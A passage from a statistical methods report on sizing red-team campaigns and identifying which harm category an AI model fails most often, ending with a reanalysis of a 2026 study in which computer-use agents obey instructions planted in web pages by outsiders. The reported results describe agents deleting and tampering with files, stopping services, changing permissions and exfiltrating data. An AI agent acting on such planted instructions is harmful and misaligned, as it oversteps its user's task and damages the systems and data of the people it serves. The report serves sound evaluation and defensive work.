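For picking, the planner leaves out d_β. *Sample Size Determination for Multiple Many-One and Pairwise Comparisons of Proportions* (2001) gives formulas based on this transformation for comparisons with a known control and for all-pairs comparisons. The MCB version above is this report's own adaptation. The 2001 paper also distinguishes between detecting every true difference, detecting at least one, and detecting a particular one. Naming requires the first, because all nine comparisons must succeed in the same campaign.

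| True rates (worst, others) | Picking | Naming | Naming, arcsine version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 45% | 290 | 1,014 | 1,021 |
| 20%, 10% | 147 | 513 | 509 |
| 15%, 5% | 103 | 359 | 346 |

The gap is 10 points in every row. The two versions differ by less than 4%, so the choice between them matters much less than the assumed rates. Both versions become less reliable as failures become rarer, and failure rates of 1% or less need a different approach.

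The middle row has the same rates as an earlier example, in which 50 prompts per category were enough to pick the worst category in only 64% of campaigns. Raising that share to 95% takes about 147 prompts per category.

The figures for naming are slightly cautious. Standard MCB bases its margin on the average variance of all ten categories, and in the bottom row nine of the ten have the lower variance. Using the average would therefore shrink the margin and reduce the requirement from 359 prompts per category to fewer than 290. But the average understates the noise in any comparison with the worst category, so 359 is safer to plan with.

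A sample size planned for low failure rates is far too small if the rates turn out to be high. Suppose a team writes 360 prompts per category, expecting rates of 15% and 5%, but the true rates are 55% and 45%. The gap is still 10 points, but the probability of naming the worst category falls from 90% to about 18%.

*Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations* (1957), which first adapted Bechhofer's method to yes-or-no outcomes, has tables of the sample size for two, three, four and ten groups, with gaps from 5 to 50 points and guarantees from 50% to 99%. The main tables assume nothing about the rates, but an alternative specification lets experimenters who know more add an upper limit on the second-highest rate. A red team could base this limit on tests of the model's previous version, with some allowance in case the new version is less safe.

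### What 2,000 prompts can show

Often the budget comes first. A team with 2,000 prompts for ten categories has 200 for each, and the standard error of a difference is 5 points at the largest variance. Turning the formulas around gives the smallest gap that the campaign can handle:

- for picking with a 5% error rate, Δ = 2.417 × 0.05, or about 0.12;
- for naming with 90% power, Δ = (2.417 + 2.109) × 0.05, or about 0.23.

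If the true gap is 10 points, the campaign will pick the worst category seven times in eight but name it less than 4% of the time. Lower failure rates reduce the smallest gaps here too, to about 6.6 points for picking and 14.5 points for naming when the nine other categories are at 5%.

By the same calculation, a small test set can reliably identify its worst category only when the gap is large. The MLCommons benchmark described earlier has 24 basic prompts in each of eleven categories. With one attempt per prompt and rates centred on 50%, the gap would have to be roughly 55 points for a 90% chance of naming the worst category. Normal approximations are crude with so few prompts, but a more exact calculation would not bring that figure down to 10 points.

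This arithmetic is most useful before the campaign, while the team can still change its goal. If the team can run only 2,000 prompts and expects gaps of about 10 points, it can plan to pick a category for repair and publish a candidate set, without claiming that any single category is the worst.

### Fewer categories

Adding categories increases the total number of prompts needed. There are more categories to fill, and each one needs more prompts because the critical value is larger.

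| Categories (k) | Picking, per category | Naming, per category | Naming, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 136 | 429 | 858 |
| 4 | 213 | 721 | 2,884 |
| 7 | 263 | 912 | 6,384 |
| 10 | 293 | 1,025 | 10,250 |

These figures again use a 10-point gap and the largest variance. Going from two categories to ten multiplies the prompts per category by 2.4 and the total by 12. Most of the increase in the total comes from having five times as many categories.

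*Where Does the Union Bound Go?* explains why the first effect is modest. In methods that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, the number of competitors usually appears only inside a logarithm in the stopping threshold. As the permitted error rate shrinks towards zero, the required sample size depends mainly on that rate, and the number of competitors adds only a smaller term. That term is still noticeable at an error rate of 5%, where going from four categories to ten increases the number of prompts needed per category for naming by 42%.

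Merging ten categories into four can increase the number of prompts needed, because a merged category's failure rate is an average over its parts. If the worst merged category still fails 10 points more often than the others, each merged category needs about 720 prompts, and the total falls from 10,250 to under 2,900. But if the worst original category fails 10 points more often than all the others, and the team merges it in equal proportions with one of them, the merged category is only 5 points worse than the rest. Identifying it then takes about 2,880 prompts per merged category and more than 11,500 in total, which is more than the original plan required. Even then, the result would only show that the worst category is probably in the merged pair.

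Merging works when the team has reason to expect similar failure rates within each merged group, for example because the prompts ask for closely related kinds of help. The team should also choose the groups before it sees the results, because merging categories on the basis of their high scores brings back the selection effect that MCB is meant to control.

### Correlated estimates: a method from clinical trials

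The formulas above assume that errors in different categories are independent. *Power Analysis in a SMART Design* (Artman, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2018) removes that assumption and gives the fullest modern treatment of sample size for MCB. A SMART is a clinical trial that randomizes patients more than once, with later treatments depending on how each patient responded to the first. It compares whole treatment plans, such as "start with drug A, and add counselling if it does not work". One patient's history can fit several plans, so the estimates for those plans are correlated.

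Artman and colleagues define power as the probability that MCB rules out every plan whose true outcome is at least Δ_min worse than the best plan's. Power doesn't depend on whether plans closer to the best are also ruled out. This definition suits a red team that would accept a short list of categories. When every other category is at least Δ_min less failure-prone than the worst, ruling them all out identifies the worst.

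An inferior plan can lose to any plan that does better, which makes the exact probability awkward to compute. Artman and colleagues count only its comparison with the true best. The calculated power can then be too low but never too high. They obtain it by simulation:

1. From the variances and correlations of the estimates, calculate a critical value for each plan.
2. Draw many sets of random errors with the same correlations.
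3. Count the share of draws in which the best plan beats every plan at least Δ_min behind by more than the required margin.

The planner can calculate the sample size without trial and error. For each draw, the planner calculates how large √n must be for the best plan's lead over each inferior plan to exceed the margin, and keeps the largest value. For 80% power, the planner takes the 80th percentile of these largest values across draws and squares it to get n.

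When all estimates are independent with variance σ²/n and all gaps equal Δ, the required √n for plan i is (√2·σ/Δ)(d_α + Vᵢ). Here Vᵢ is the chance error in the difference between plan i and the best plan, in standard errors. The largest Vᵢ stays below d_β with probability 1 − β, so replacing Vᵢ with d_β and squaring gives n = 2σ²(d_α + d_β)²/Δ², which is the naming formula.

The manual for smartsizer, the R package that implements the method, includes an example with six independent groups, σ² = 1, a gap of 0.5, a 5% error rate and 80% power. The package and the naming formula, with d_α = 2.234 and d_β = 1.535, both give 114. A red team with separate prompts in each category would need 114 prompts per category, or 684 across the six.

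A second example in the manual has four groups, with gaps of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5 and slight correlations between some of the estimates. The program calculates a required sample size of 347. The naming formula would give about 580 if all three gaps were 0.2 and the estimates were uncorrelated, which again shows how cautious it can be to assume equal gaps.

Correlation between the estimates for different categories can reduce the number of prompts needed. Artman and colleagues prove that if every pair of estimates has the same correlation ρ and every estimate has the same variance, power rises with ρ. The variance of each difference is then multiplied by 1 − ρ, and so is the required sample size. When the categories are deployment settings, a red team can take advantage of this by sending the same requests to the chat window, the email assistant and the other settings. With ten settings, a correlation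 of 0.5 between them would lower the requirement from 1,025 requests per setting to about 512. Similarity among prompts within a category, however, raises the number needed.

Artman and colleagues applied the method to EXTEND, a trial of treatment plans built around naltrexone, a drug that reduces the pleasurable effects of alcohol. The trial had 250 participants and compared eight plans by a score for alcohol craving, where lower is better. The researchers calculated the power, here the probability that a trial of that size would rule out every plan at least 2 points worse than the best. The power was 27% with a basic weighting method for estimating the outcomes, and reaching 80% would have taken 717 participants. A refined method that also used information about each patient raised the power to 46% and lowered the number needed for 80% to 482. In the actual data, the basic method ruled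 out no plans and the refined method ruled out two.

These power figures are rough because the calculation took the plans' outcomes from the trial itself. The observed gaps behind the top group tend to be too large, for the same reason that the highest observed rate tends to be too high, so the required sample size may well be larger. The comparison between the two estimation methods is more reliable because it depends mainly on their standard errors.

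The same paper's simulations show that a careless assumption about variance can make a planned sample much too small. In one trial design, a planner who assumed uncorrelated estimates, each with a variance of 1, would enroll about 100 people for 80% power, but the simulated trials needed 400 to 450. Artman and colleagues recommend taking the variances and correlations from a pilot study. Using the largest possible variance protects a red team against a wrong guess about failure rates, but not against prompts that are near-copies of one another. A pilot would help reveal how similar the outcomes of those prompts are.

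## Yes-or-no outcomes: Wilcox's test for the largest of several probabilities

The standard MCB margin uses one standard deviation for every category and assumes that observed failure rates are normally distributed. Neither assumption fits yes-or-no outcomes well. The variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the failure rate, so it is 0.0475 at a failure rate of 5% and more than five times as large, 0.25, at 50%. When a category has only a few failures, its observed rate moves in coarse steps and cannot fall below zero, so a smooth, symmetrical normal curve fits it poorly.

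### Unequal variances and small counts

Averaging the variances does the most harm when the leading categories have much higher variances than the rest. Suppose two of ten categories fail almost exactly half the time, one slightly more often than the other, while the other eight fail at 5%. The average variance is 0.088, but both leaders have a variance of 0.25. The margin is therefore only 1.43 standard errors of the difference between them, when it should be 2.42. The probability of ruling out the true worst category is then 7.6%, above the permitted 5% (own calculation, normal approximation).

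An analyst can avoid this by calculating a separate standard error for each pair of categories from the variances of those two alone. The table's critical values d are still large enough if no category fails more than half the time. The worst category then has the largest variance, so comparisons with it share more of their error than the table assumes, and a slightly smaller d would be enough. If failure rates may exceed 50%, the value for independent comparisons, 2.53 for ten categories, is a safe choice (own derivation).

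Estimating a separate variance for each category does not help when failure rates are near zero. A category with no failures has an estimated variance of zero, so the analysis treats its rate as known exactly. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, measured how often intervals covered single rates between 2% and 98% in small samples. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, covered the true rate only 82.6% of the time on average, and 16.6% of the time in the worst setting. The Wilson interval averaged 95.3% coverage and never fell below 90%.

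The Wilson interval is also more reliable than one published warning suggests. With 25 observations and a true rate of 15%, it misses the true rate 4.3% of the time by exact calculation, whereas Wilcox (2020), in *A Note on Inferences About the Probability of Success*, reports 11.7%. The paper has a special rule for samples with exactly one success, which sets the upper limit as low as if there had been none. Applying that rule to the Wilson interval raises the miss rate to 11.9%, so the rule probably explains the discrepancy (own calculations).

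Statisticians have four main remedies for comparing several rates.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A separate variance for each pair | Unequal variances | Fails when a category has no failures, or nothing but failures |
| Added pseudo-observations | Zero variances and intervals that are too short near 0 and 1 | Pulls every rate slightly towards 50% |
| Arcsine scale | Makes the variance nearly the same at every rate | Gaps are no longer in percentage points, and very small counts remain a problem |
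| Simulation | The coarse steps of small counts | The result depends on the rates used in the simulation |

Pseudo-observations are imaginary outcomes added to the data. Adding one harmful and one harmless output turns a category's 0 failures in 50 into 1 in 52, a rate of 1.9% with a standard error of about the same size. According to *Multiple comparisons of k binomial proportions* (2013), earlier work had found that the usual intervals performed poorly at low rates, even with a correction for multiple comparisons, and that this small addition greatly improved them. In the paper's own simulations, a procedure based on the arcsine scale kept the familywise error rate close to its target.

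### How Wilcox's test works

Rand Wilcox combined the last two remedies in a test designed for the question of which group has the highest rate. Wilcox (2020), in *Identifying Which of J Independent Binomial Distributions Has the Largest Probability*, compares the group with the highest observed rate with each of the others. Unlike Bechhofer's method, the test does not require the user to choose a smallest gap that matters. In red-teaming terms, the steps are:

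1. Compute a two-sided p-value for the top category against each other category, using a test by Kulinskaya, Morgenthaler and Staudte that works on the arcsine scale.
2. Estimate a single failure rate from all the categories together, and simulate many campaigns in which every category has that rate.
3. In each simulated campaign, compute the p-values for the top category against the second, the third and so on. For each position, find the critical p-value that chance alone would reach in 5% of campaigns.
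4. Multiply all the critical p-values by a common factor f, chosen to bring the familywise error rate to 5%.
5. Conclude that the top category is worse than each category whose p-value is at or below its critical value. If that holds for all of them, name the top category. Otherwise, name none.

The critical values are much smaller for lower-ranked groups. For four groups of 35 with a common rate of 50%, Wilcox obtained 0.094 for the second-highest group, 0.0345 for the third and 0.006 for the lowest, before the adjustment in step 4. Even when all four groups have the same true rate, the highest observed rate tends to be much further from the lowest than from the second-highest, so the top group's lead over the lowest has to be much larger to be surprising.

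The critical values also depend on the common rate. At 10% they rise to 0.122, 0.051 and 0.011, partly because the underlying test gives fewer false positives than intended at low rates. When Wilcox applied it to two groups of 20 that both had a rate of 10%, it found a difference in 1.4% of trials instead of 5%. The simulation compensates by loosening the critical values.

The critical values depend on the true rates, which are unknown, so no single table could replace the simulation. Other tests have the same difficulty. In *Power analysis, sample size calculation for testing the largest binomial probability*, Nguyen and Jiang (2020) found that the null distribution of a likelihood-ratio test for this problem also depends on the underlying rates, although a standard chi-squared distribution gives a conservative approximation.

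### Error rates in Wilcox's simulations

Wilcox calls the full procedure ECP and compares it with a simpler version, EQA, which starts from the same critical p-value for every position. The simulations covered four groups of 20 or 40 and eight groups of 20, with all groups sharing the same rate, from 10% to 50%. The familywise error rate of ECP stayed between 0.045 and 0.061, close to the target of 0.05. EQA did about as well with four groups, but its error rate reached 0.104 with eight groups at a shared rate of 50%. In that setting, a Bonferroni correction for the seven comparisons gave 0.11.

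Bonferroni fails here even though it is usually too cautious. Wilcox attributes this to the difficulty of controlling individual tests at very small error rates. A simpler explanation is that the top group was chosen after the data came in. The difference between the top and lowest groups is then the largest of all 28 pairwise differences among eight groups, so a correction for seven comparisons is too weak. With normal data, the same correction would produce at least one false difference about 12% of the time (own calculation), close to Wilcox's 0.11. MCB only has to correct for k − 1 comparisons because it does not count finding a difference between equal groups as an error.

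### At least one rejection, or all of them

Wilcox defines the familywise error rate as the probability of one or more false rejections. But equation 3 of the paper, which determines f, sets the probability that *all* the tests reject to 5%. Before the adjustment, each test rejects in 5% of simulated campaigns, so all of them reject together in at most 5%. Raising that joint probability to 5% requires an f of at least 1, which makes the critical values no stricter than without a correction.

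The reported results fit the verbal definition rather than the equation. With eight equal groups and a Bonferroni correction, all seven tests would almost never reject together, so the 0.11 must be the probability of at least one rejection. ECP's error rates are reported with that figure and presumably measure the same thing. An analyst who programs the procedure should therefore choose f so that *at least one* test rejects in 5% of simulated campaigns. The printed equation would produce a looser test.

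The same ambiguity affects the reported power. Wilcox defines power as the probability that all the tests reject, which is the probability of naming a winner. With 20 observations per group and rates of 20% in three groups and 50% in the fourth, the reported power is 0.605 for ECP and 0.502 for EQA. With rates of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, it is 0.368 for ECP and 0.387 for EQA.

The second pair of figures also looks like the probability of at least one rejection, because it is too high to be the probability of naming the right group. The 80% group leads all the others by four or more successes out of 20 in only 21% of experiments, and a lead of three, such as 17 against 14, has a p-value of about 0.28 (own calculations). In the first setting, MCB would require a lead of about six out of 20 and would name the right group in roughly 35% of experiments (own calculation). A red team should not plan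 a campaign assuming that ECP would name the worst category 60% of the time under those conditions.

### Two notions of error on the same data

Wilcox illustrates the method with data from a study of older adults, grouped by education. The outcome is whether a person's score on a depression questionnaire indicates at least mild depression.

| Education | People | Observed rate | p-value against the first group | Critical p-value (ECP) |
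|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 136 | 48.5% | | |
| High school | 89 | 32.6% | 0.018 | 0.0808 |
| Some college | 158 | 29.7% | 0.002 | 0.0337 |
| Four years of college | 48 | 27.1% | 0.009 | 0.0139 |
| Postgraduate | 29 | 24.1% | 0.014 | 0.0040 |

The first three comparisons are significant and the last is not, so ECP declares no winner. The last comparison is with the group that has the *lowest* observed rate. That group has only 29 members, and because it ranks last, its comparison must meet the strictest critical value.

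MCB would lead to the opposite conclusion. It requires only one-sided p-values, which are half the two-sided ones: 0.009, 0.001, 0.0045 and 0.007. All four are below 0.0125, the threshold under even a Bonferroni correction for four comparisons, so MCB identifies the least educated group as the one with the highest rate (own calculation).

The two methods give different results because they control different errors. Wilcox's test counts any claimed difference between equal groups as an error, so it has to allow for the wide gap that chance produces between the highest and lowest observed rates among five equal groups. Hsu's method counts it as an error only if the method rules out a group whose rate is strictly higher than all the others, or names one group as the highest when another's rate is strictly higher. When a red team is looking for the worst category, the one with the lowest observed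 rate is usually the least plausible candidate, so it makes little sense to apply the strictest threshold to that comparison.

ECP is more lenient than MCB when comparing the leader with the runner-up. A critical p-value of 0.0808 corresponds to a lead of 1.75 standard errors, while MCB requires 2.16 for five categories of equal size. This leniency is risky because ECP sets its critical values as if all the rates were equal. If two categories tie for the highest rate and the rest are far below, only the comparison between those two is in doubt. ECP would then declare a false winner in about 8% of campaigns at that critical value, compared with about 3% for MCB (own calculations, normal approximation). Wilcox simulated the error rate only for the case where all the rates are equal, so this problem could not appear in his results.

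The earlier example with categories A to D shows the same contrast. With 200 prompts each, A had 62 failures and B had 44, a lead barely larger than the margin. Kulinskaya's test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.042 for A against B. ECP's critical value for the runner-up would be above 0.05, so it would name A. With four categories, MCB excludes B only if the one-sided p-value is at most 0.0196. It is 0.021, so B narrowly stays in the candidate set (own calculations, with a normal approximation for the critical values).

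It is safer to report both A and B. More generally, a team can keep MCB's definition of error and replace only the comparison based on the normal distribution. The team then rules out a category when its one-sided p-value against the top category is small enough. The limit is 0.0196 for four categories and 0.0078 for ten. Kulinskaya's test is a reasonable way to compute the p-value because it rarely exceeded its nominal error rate in Wilcox's small-sample simulations, and then only slightly.

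### Simulations for small AI evaluations

Arawjo developed *evalstats*, a Python package that chooses statistical methods for AI evaluations, and ran many simulations to decide which corrections it should use. Some of the simulations compare 3, 5, 10 or 20 options, such as models or prompts, that are all tested on the same items. The true differences were 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations, which is about 10 or 20 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. One measure, "best-arm power", corresponds to naming. It is how often a method found the truly best option significantly different from every other option.

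| Correction | Error rate, simulated yes-or-no data | Naming power, simulated yes-or-no data | Naming power, real yes-or-no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.023 | 0.210 | 0.120 |
| Holm | 0.023 | 0.219 | 0.134 |
| Shaffer | 0.023 | 0.228 | 0.151 |
| Romano–Wolf | 0.035 | 0.228 | 0.143 |
| Friedman–Nemenyi | 0.000 | 0.078 | 0.060 |

The real data came from published and newly run benchmarks, and the simulation drew samples of 10 to 100 items from them. Shaffer's method refines Holm's by ruling out logically impossible combinations of pairwise equalities. Romano and Wolf's method resamples the data to estimate how the test statistics vary together. Friedman–Nemenyi compares ranks and was once common in machine-learning benchmarks.

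The choice among the better corrections matters little. Even the most powerful identified the best option in fewer than one in four simulated evaluations, and in about one in seven with real data. With continuous scores, the same methods identified it about 40% of the time. The rate is lower for yes-or-no data partly because such data are coarse. With 15 items, Holm's and Shaffer's methods had a familywise error rate of 0.002, when 0.05 was permitted, so the tests were much stricter than necessary.

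Resampling can fail in the other direction. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for samples of 30 or more, but Shaffer's method for all comparisons if any group has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome. A red-team category with 50 prompts and a failure rate below 10% would usually have fewer than five failures, so the exception would apply.

These results apply only partly to categories with different prompts. When two models answer the same items, their results are correlated, which makes a difference easier to detect. McNemar's test, the default in *evalstats* for a pair of yes-or-no scores, uses only the items on which the two models disagree. It does not apply to a comparison of fraud prompts with hate speech prompts, because those prompts are not paired. Without pairing, the power for a given gap and number of prompts would generally be lower. Arawjo also notes that the package's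 intervals for comparisons between separate groups have not yet been validated.

The warnings about coarse data and rare outcomes still apply, since they arise from small counts rather than from pairing. The simulations apply more directly when the categories are deployment settings and the team sends the same requests to each. Even then, they concern corrections for all pairs, so they show how hard it is to name the most failure-prone category with small samples, but not how well MCB would perform. The package can also correct for errors by an AI judge, which is a separate problem.

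### A Bayesian version of MCB

Simulation can also produce a candidate set directly. Artman, Ertefaie and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Set of Best Dynamic Treatment Regimes and Sample Size Determination*, adapted MCB to yes-or-no outcomes in the same kind of multi-stage clinical trial as their earlier work on sample size. For a red team with separate prompts in each category, the method simplifies to the following steps:

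1. Start by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After x failures in n prompts, the plausible values of a category's rate follow a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1.
2. Draw a large number of values from each category's distribution and convert each value p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
3. In every draw, subtract the log-odds of the top category from those of each other category.
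4. Set an upper limit for each of these differences, so that all the limits hold together in 95% of the draws.
5. Rule out every category whose upper limit is below zero. The others form the candidate set.

The first step has the same effect as adding pseudo-observations, because the mean of the beta distribution is (x + 1)/(n + 2). A category with no failures still has a range of plausible rates, so its variance is never zero. The method requires no normal approximation or table of critical values, because the draws reflect the unequal variances and the correlations between comparisons.

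For each difference, the analyst ranks the draws from lowest to highest, then records each draw's highest rank across all the differences. The analyst takes the 95th percentile of these highest ranks and sets each difference's upper limit at the value with that rank. In the example with categories A to D, B's upper limit would be just above zero, so the candidate set would again be A and B (own calculation, approximating the draws by a normal distribution).

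Artman and colleagues state that the set contains the true best option with at least 95% probability at any sample size. Their derivation assumes that the best option is known, but in practice the analyst has to use the category with the highest observed rate as the reference, and with little data that may be the wrong one. In large samples this does no harm, because the procedure rules out nearly the same categories as Hsu's rule (own derivation). In small samples, a team that wants a guaranteed error rate should check the procedure by simulation under several sets of true rates, including near-ties at the top.

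The planner can also set the sample size by assuming true rates and applying the method to many simulated campaigns. Artman and colleagues define power as they did in their earlier work, but they measure each option's distance from the best in log-odds, so the same distance can correspond to different gaps in percentage points. For example, a log-odds gap of 0.81 is the difference between 20% and 10%, and also between 50% and about 31%.

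Artman and colleagues applied the method to ENGAGE, a trial of four treatment plans for alcohol and cocaine dependence, using 148 patients who had not engaged with treatment in the first two weeks. The estimated probabilities of a good outcome were 38%, 41%, 19% and 22%. The method kept the first two plans, which both began with encouragement to attend an intensive outpatient programme, and ruled out the others. The calculated power with 148 patients was only about 57%, and 80% power would have required about 250.

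## Fifty test cases in seven categories: a computer-use agent study, 2026

A computer-use agent is a model that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Each test takes a full run on a virtual machine, so studies tend to use few cases. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 864 cases in which an agent working on an ordinary task, such as installing software, comes across harmful instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 50 of these cases, drawn at random from those set on a web forum.

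A case counts as a failure here if the agent carried out the planted instructions and finished the user's task in the same run. Programs checked the state of the computer afterwards, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion. Each case allowed up to ten attempts. The paper reports percentages by category, and the counts below are calculated from them.

| Category | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
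|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service disruption | 4 | 4 (100%) | 3 (75%) | 3 (75%) |
| Resource exhaustion | 4 | 3 (75%) | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) |
| File tampering | 10 | 7 (70%) | 2 (20%) | 3 (30%) |
| File deletion | 14 | 7 (50%) | 5 (36%) | 4 (29%) |
| Permission change | 6 | 3 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 1 (17%) |
| Artifact planting | 2 | 1 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 1 (50%) |
| Data exfiltration | 10 | 2 (20%) | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
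| All cases | 50 | 27 (54%) | 12 (24%) | 14 (28%) |

Service disruption (stopping a program that the system relies on) has the highest observed failure rate on all three models, but it has only four cases. Two other categories are also small, one with four cases and the other with two. Xiong and colleagues point out that one changed outcome would move the failure rates of these three categories by 25 to 50 percentage points. They include the small categories "for completeness" and write that reliable comparisons need more cases.

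The definition of failure also matters with so few test cases. On Opus 4.6, the agent carried out the planted instructions in three further cases but did not finish the user's task. The paper doesn't give their categories. If one of them was the remaining resource exhaustion case, counting it as a failure would raise that category to 100%, level with service disruption.

### MCB when every case fails

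The categories differ in size, so the calculation needs the version of MCB that uses a separate standard error for each pair of categories. *Identifying Key Influencers using an Egocentric Network-based Randomized Design* gives this version. With seven categories, it is safe to require a lead of 2.39 standard errors, the critical value for six independent comparisons.

On Opus 4.6, the calculation goes wrong at the first step, estimating the variance. All four service disruption cases failed, so the category's estimated variance is zero, just as it would be with no failures. Service disruption leads file deletion by 50 points, and the standard error of that difference comes from file deletion alone. It is √(0.25/14), or 13.4 points. The lead is 3.7 standard errors, so MCB rules out file deletion as the most failure-prone category. It also rules out permission change and data exfiltration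 (own calculation).

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found the same fault in ordinary confidence intervals on a 20-question tool-use benchmark, where some intervals shrank to a single point.

Suppose file deletion were truly the worst category, with a failure rate of 60%, and service disruption's rate were only slightly lower. All four service disruption cases would fail in about 13% of campaigns, and in most of those MCB would rule out file deletion. This one comparison would therefore eliminate the worst category in about 9% of campaigns, although the permitted error for all the comparisons together is 5% (own calculation).

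On Opus 4.8, the same problem affects artifact planting. Neither of its two cases failed, so its estimated variance is also zero, and MCB rules it out as the most failure-prone category by 3.5 standard errors. But even with a true failure rate of 50%, two cases would produce no failures a quarter of the time.

Standard MCB averages the variances of all seven categories, which hides the zero variance. On Opus 4.6, it then rules out only data exfiltration as the most failure-prone category. This result is more sensible, but it still relies on a normal approximation for a category with four cases.

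### Exact binomial intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval doesn't use the normal approximation or the estimated variance, which is zero when every case fails. Its lower limit is the true failure rate at which the chance of seeing at least the observed number of failures equals a small value a. Its upper limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing at most that number equals a. With four failures in four cases, the lower limit solves p⁴ = a. A two-sided 95% interval sets a to 0.025, so the lower limit is 0.025^(1/4), or 39.8%. Four failures in four cases are therefore compatible with a true failure rate of 40%.

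For other counts, software computes the limits from the beta distribution. With x failures in n cases, the lower limit is the a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1, and the upper limit is the 1 − a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) gives these formulas and notes that the guarantee usually makes the intervals wider than necessary, particularly in small samples.

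Statisticians disagree about whether exact confidence intervals are worth their extra width. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), "exact" means that the coverage is at least the stated level at every possible true rate, but many recent authors prefer methods that reach the stated level on average. Bowyer and colleagues also accept average coverage and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. With four cases, however, the average can be misleading. The Wilson interval for four failures in four starts at 51%, and the one for no failures ends at 49%. If the true rate is 50%, the interval therefore misses it whenever all four outcomes are alike, which happens 12.5% of the time (own calculation). Exact intervals seem worth the extra width for a claim about which category is worst.

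The intervals also have to allow for seven categories. An analyst can rule out a category as the worst when its upper limit is below another category's lower limit. This wrongly removes the worst category only if its upper limit is too low or one of the other six lower limits is too high. Giving each of these seven possible errors a probability of 0.05/7, or about 0.7%, keeps the total probability of this mistake at 5% or less. The table shows the result for Opus 4.6, next to the standard errors from the failed MCB calculation (own calculations).

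| Category | Observed rate | Distance behind the leader, in standard errors | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service disruption | 100% | | 29.1% to 100% |
| Resource exhaustion | 75% | 1.2 | 12.5% to 99.8% |
| File tampering | 70% | 2.1 | 28.1% to 95.8% |
| File deletion | 50% | 3.7 | 18.3% to 81.7% |
| Permission change | 50% | 2.4 | 7.5% to 92.5% |
| Artifact planting | 50% | 1.4 | 0.4% to 99.6% |
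| Data exfiltration | 20% | 6.3 | 1.3% to 63.0% |

The highest lower limit is 29.1% and the lowest upper limit is 63.0%, so the candidate set contains all seven categories. The same method also keeps all seven for the other two models.

Comparing separate intervals is a cautious method. Klein, Wright and Wieczorek (2020), in *A joint confidence region for an overall ranking of populations*, use overlapping intervals to express the uncertainty of a whole ranking, such as that of US states by travel time to work. A later paper from the US Census Bureau, *A Joint Confidence Region for a Ranking Based on Differences* (2024), uses intervals for the differences. An exact test of the difference is also sharper here. Boschloo's test gives the highest probability, across every rate that two categories might share, of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one. For service disruption against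 data exfiltration on Opus 4.6, that probability is 0.0054, below the Bonferroni limit of 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The test therefore rules out data exfiltration as the most failure-prone category and leaves six candidates. It rules out nothing on the other two models (own calculations).

### How easily four cases reach the top

If a category has four cases and a true failure rate of 50%, there is a 31% chance that three or more cases will fail and a 6% chance that all four will. With ten cases and the same true rate, the chance of an observed failure rate of 75% or higher is only about 5%.

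If all seven categories had a true rate of 50%, at least one of the three smallest would have an observed rate of 75% or more in 65% of campaigns. At least one of the four larger categories would do so in only 23% of campaigns, even though they contain 40 of the 50 cases (own calculations, assuming independent cases).

Suppose that service disruption is the worst category, with a true rate of 75%, and that the other six have true rates of 50%. With these category sizes, service disruption would have the highest observed rate, without a tie, in only 39% of campaigns (own calculation), so the design is too small even to pick the worst category reliably.

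These calculations treat the cases as independent, but they may not be, because the testing system learned from each failed attack and applied what it learned to later cases. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the outcomes may depend on the order of the cases.

### The same leader on three models

Service disruption had the highest failure rate on all three models, with ten failures in twelve results. The models were tested on the same four cases, so their agreement adds less evidence if they tend to respond similarly.

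If service disruption were no worse than average, each of its cases would fail at the model's overall rate of 54%, 24% or 28%. The probability of failure counts this high on all three models would then be about 1 in 3,700 if the models' results were independent. It would be about 1 in 50 if the cases had the same order of difficulty for every model, so that any case that failed on Opus 4.8 also failed on the two models with higher overall rates. The true probability is probably between these extremes. Both figures overstate the evidence somewhat, because the same run of failures could have appeared in another small category (own calculations).

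The Opus 4.6 result alone has a probability of 8.5% under the same assumption, so the other two models do add evidence, but only that these four cases are easier than average to attack. A claim about service disruption in general needs more cases, and testing more models doesn't add any. In their benchmark, Liao and colleagues list only two harmful goals of this type, each of which stops a particular service, and vary the user's task and the wording around them. The four cases therefore involve at most two different goals.

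The order of categories can also change when the attack and the models change, even if every model in a study agrees. Liao and colleagues group the harms into three broad classes:

- *Confidentiality* is data exfiltration.
- *Integrity* covers file deletion, file tampering and permission change.
- *Availability* covers service disruption, resource exhaustion and artifact planting.

They tested seven agent configurations on three web platforms with an earlier attack, and counted a case as a failure if any of its three runs failed. Integrity had a higher failure rate than availability in all 21 combinations of configuration and platform. In the 50 cases run by Xiong and colleagues, availability had the higher rate on all three models: 80% against 57% for integrity on Opus 4.6, 40% against 23% on Opus 4.8, and 50% against 27% on Gemini 3.5 Flash (own grouping). The two studies differ in their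 models, attacks and definitions of failure, so the comparison can't show what caused the reversal. It does show that all 21 results in one study can depend on a shared cause that is absent from another.

### What would have been enough

If one category fails 75% of the time and the other six fail 50% of the time, naming it with a 5% error rate and 90% power takes 128 independent cases per category by the naming formula, or about 900 in all. Picking it with a 5% error rate takes 37 per category, or about 260 in all. If the other six failed only 25% of the time, naming it would take roughly 28 per category, or just under 200 in all (own calculations).

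The cost would be manageable. Xiong and colleagues put the cost of one agent run through all 50 cases at about $250 for Opus 4.8 and $25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At those prices, one run through 900 cases would cost about $4,500 with Opus or $450 with Gemini, and repeated attempts would add to that.

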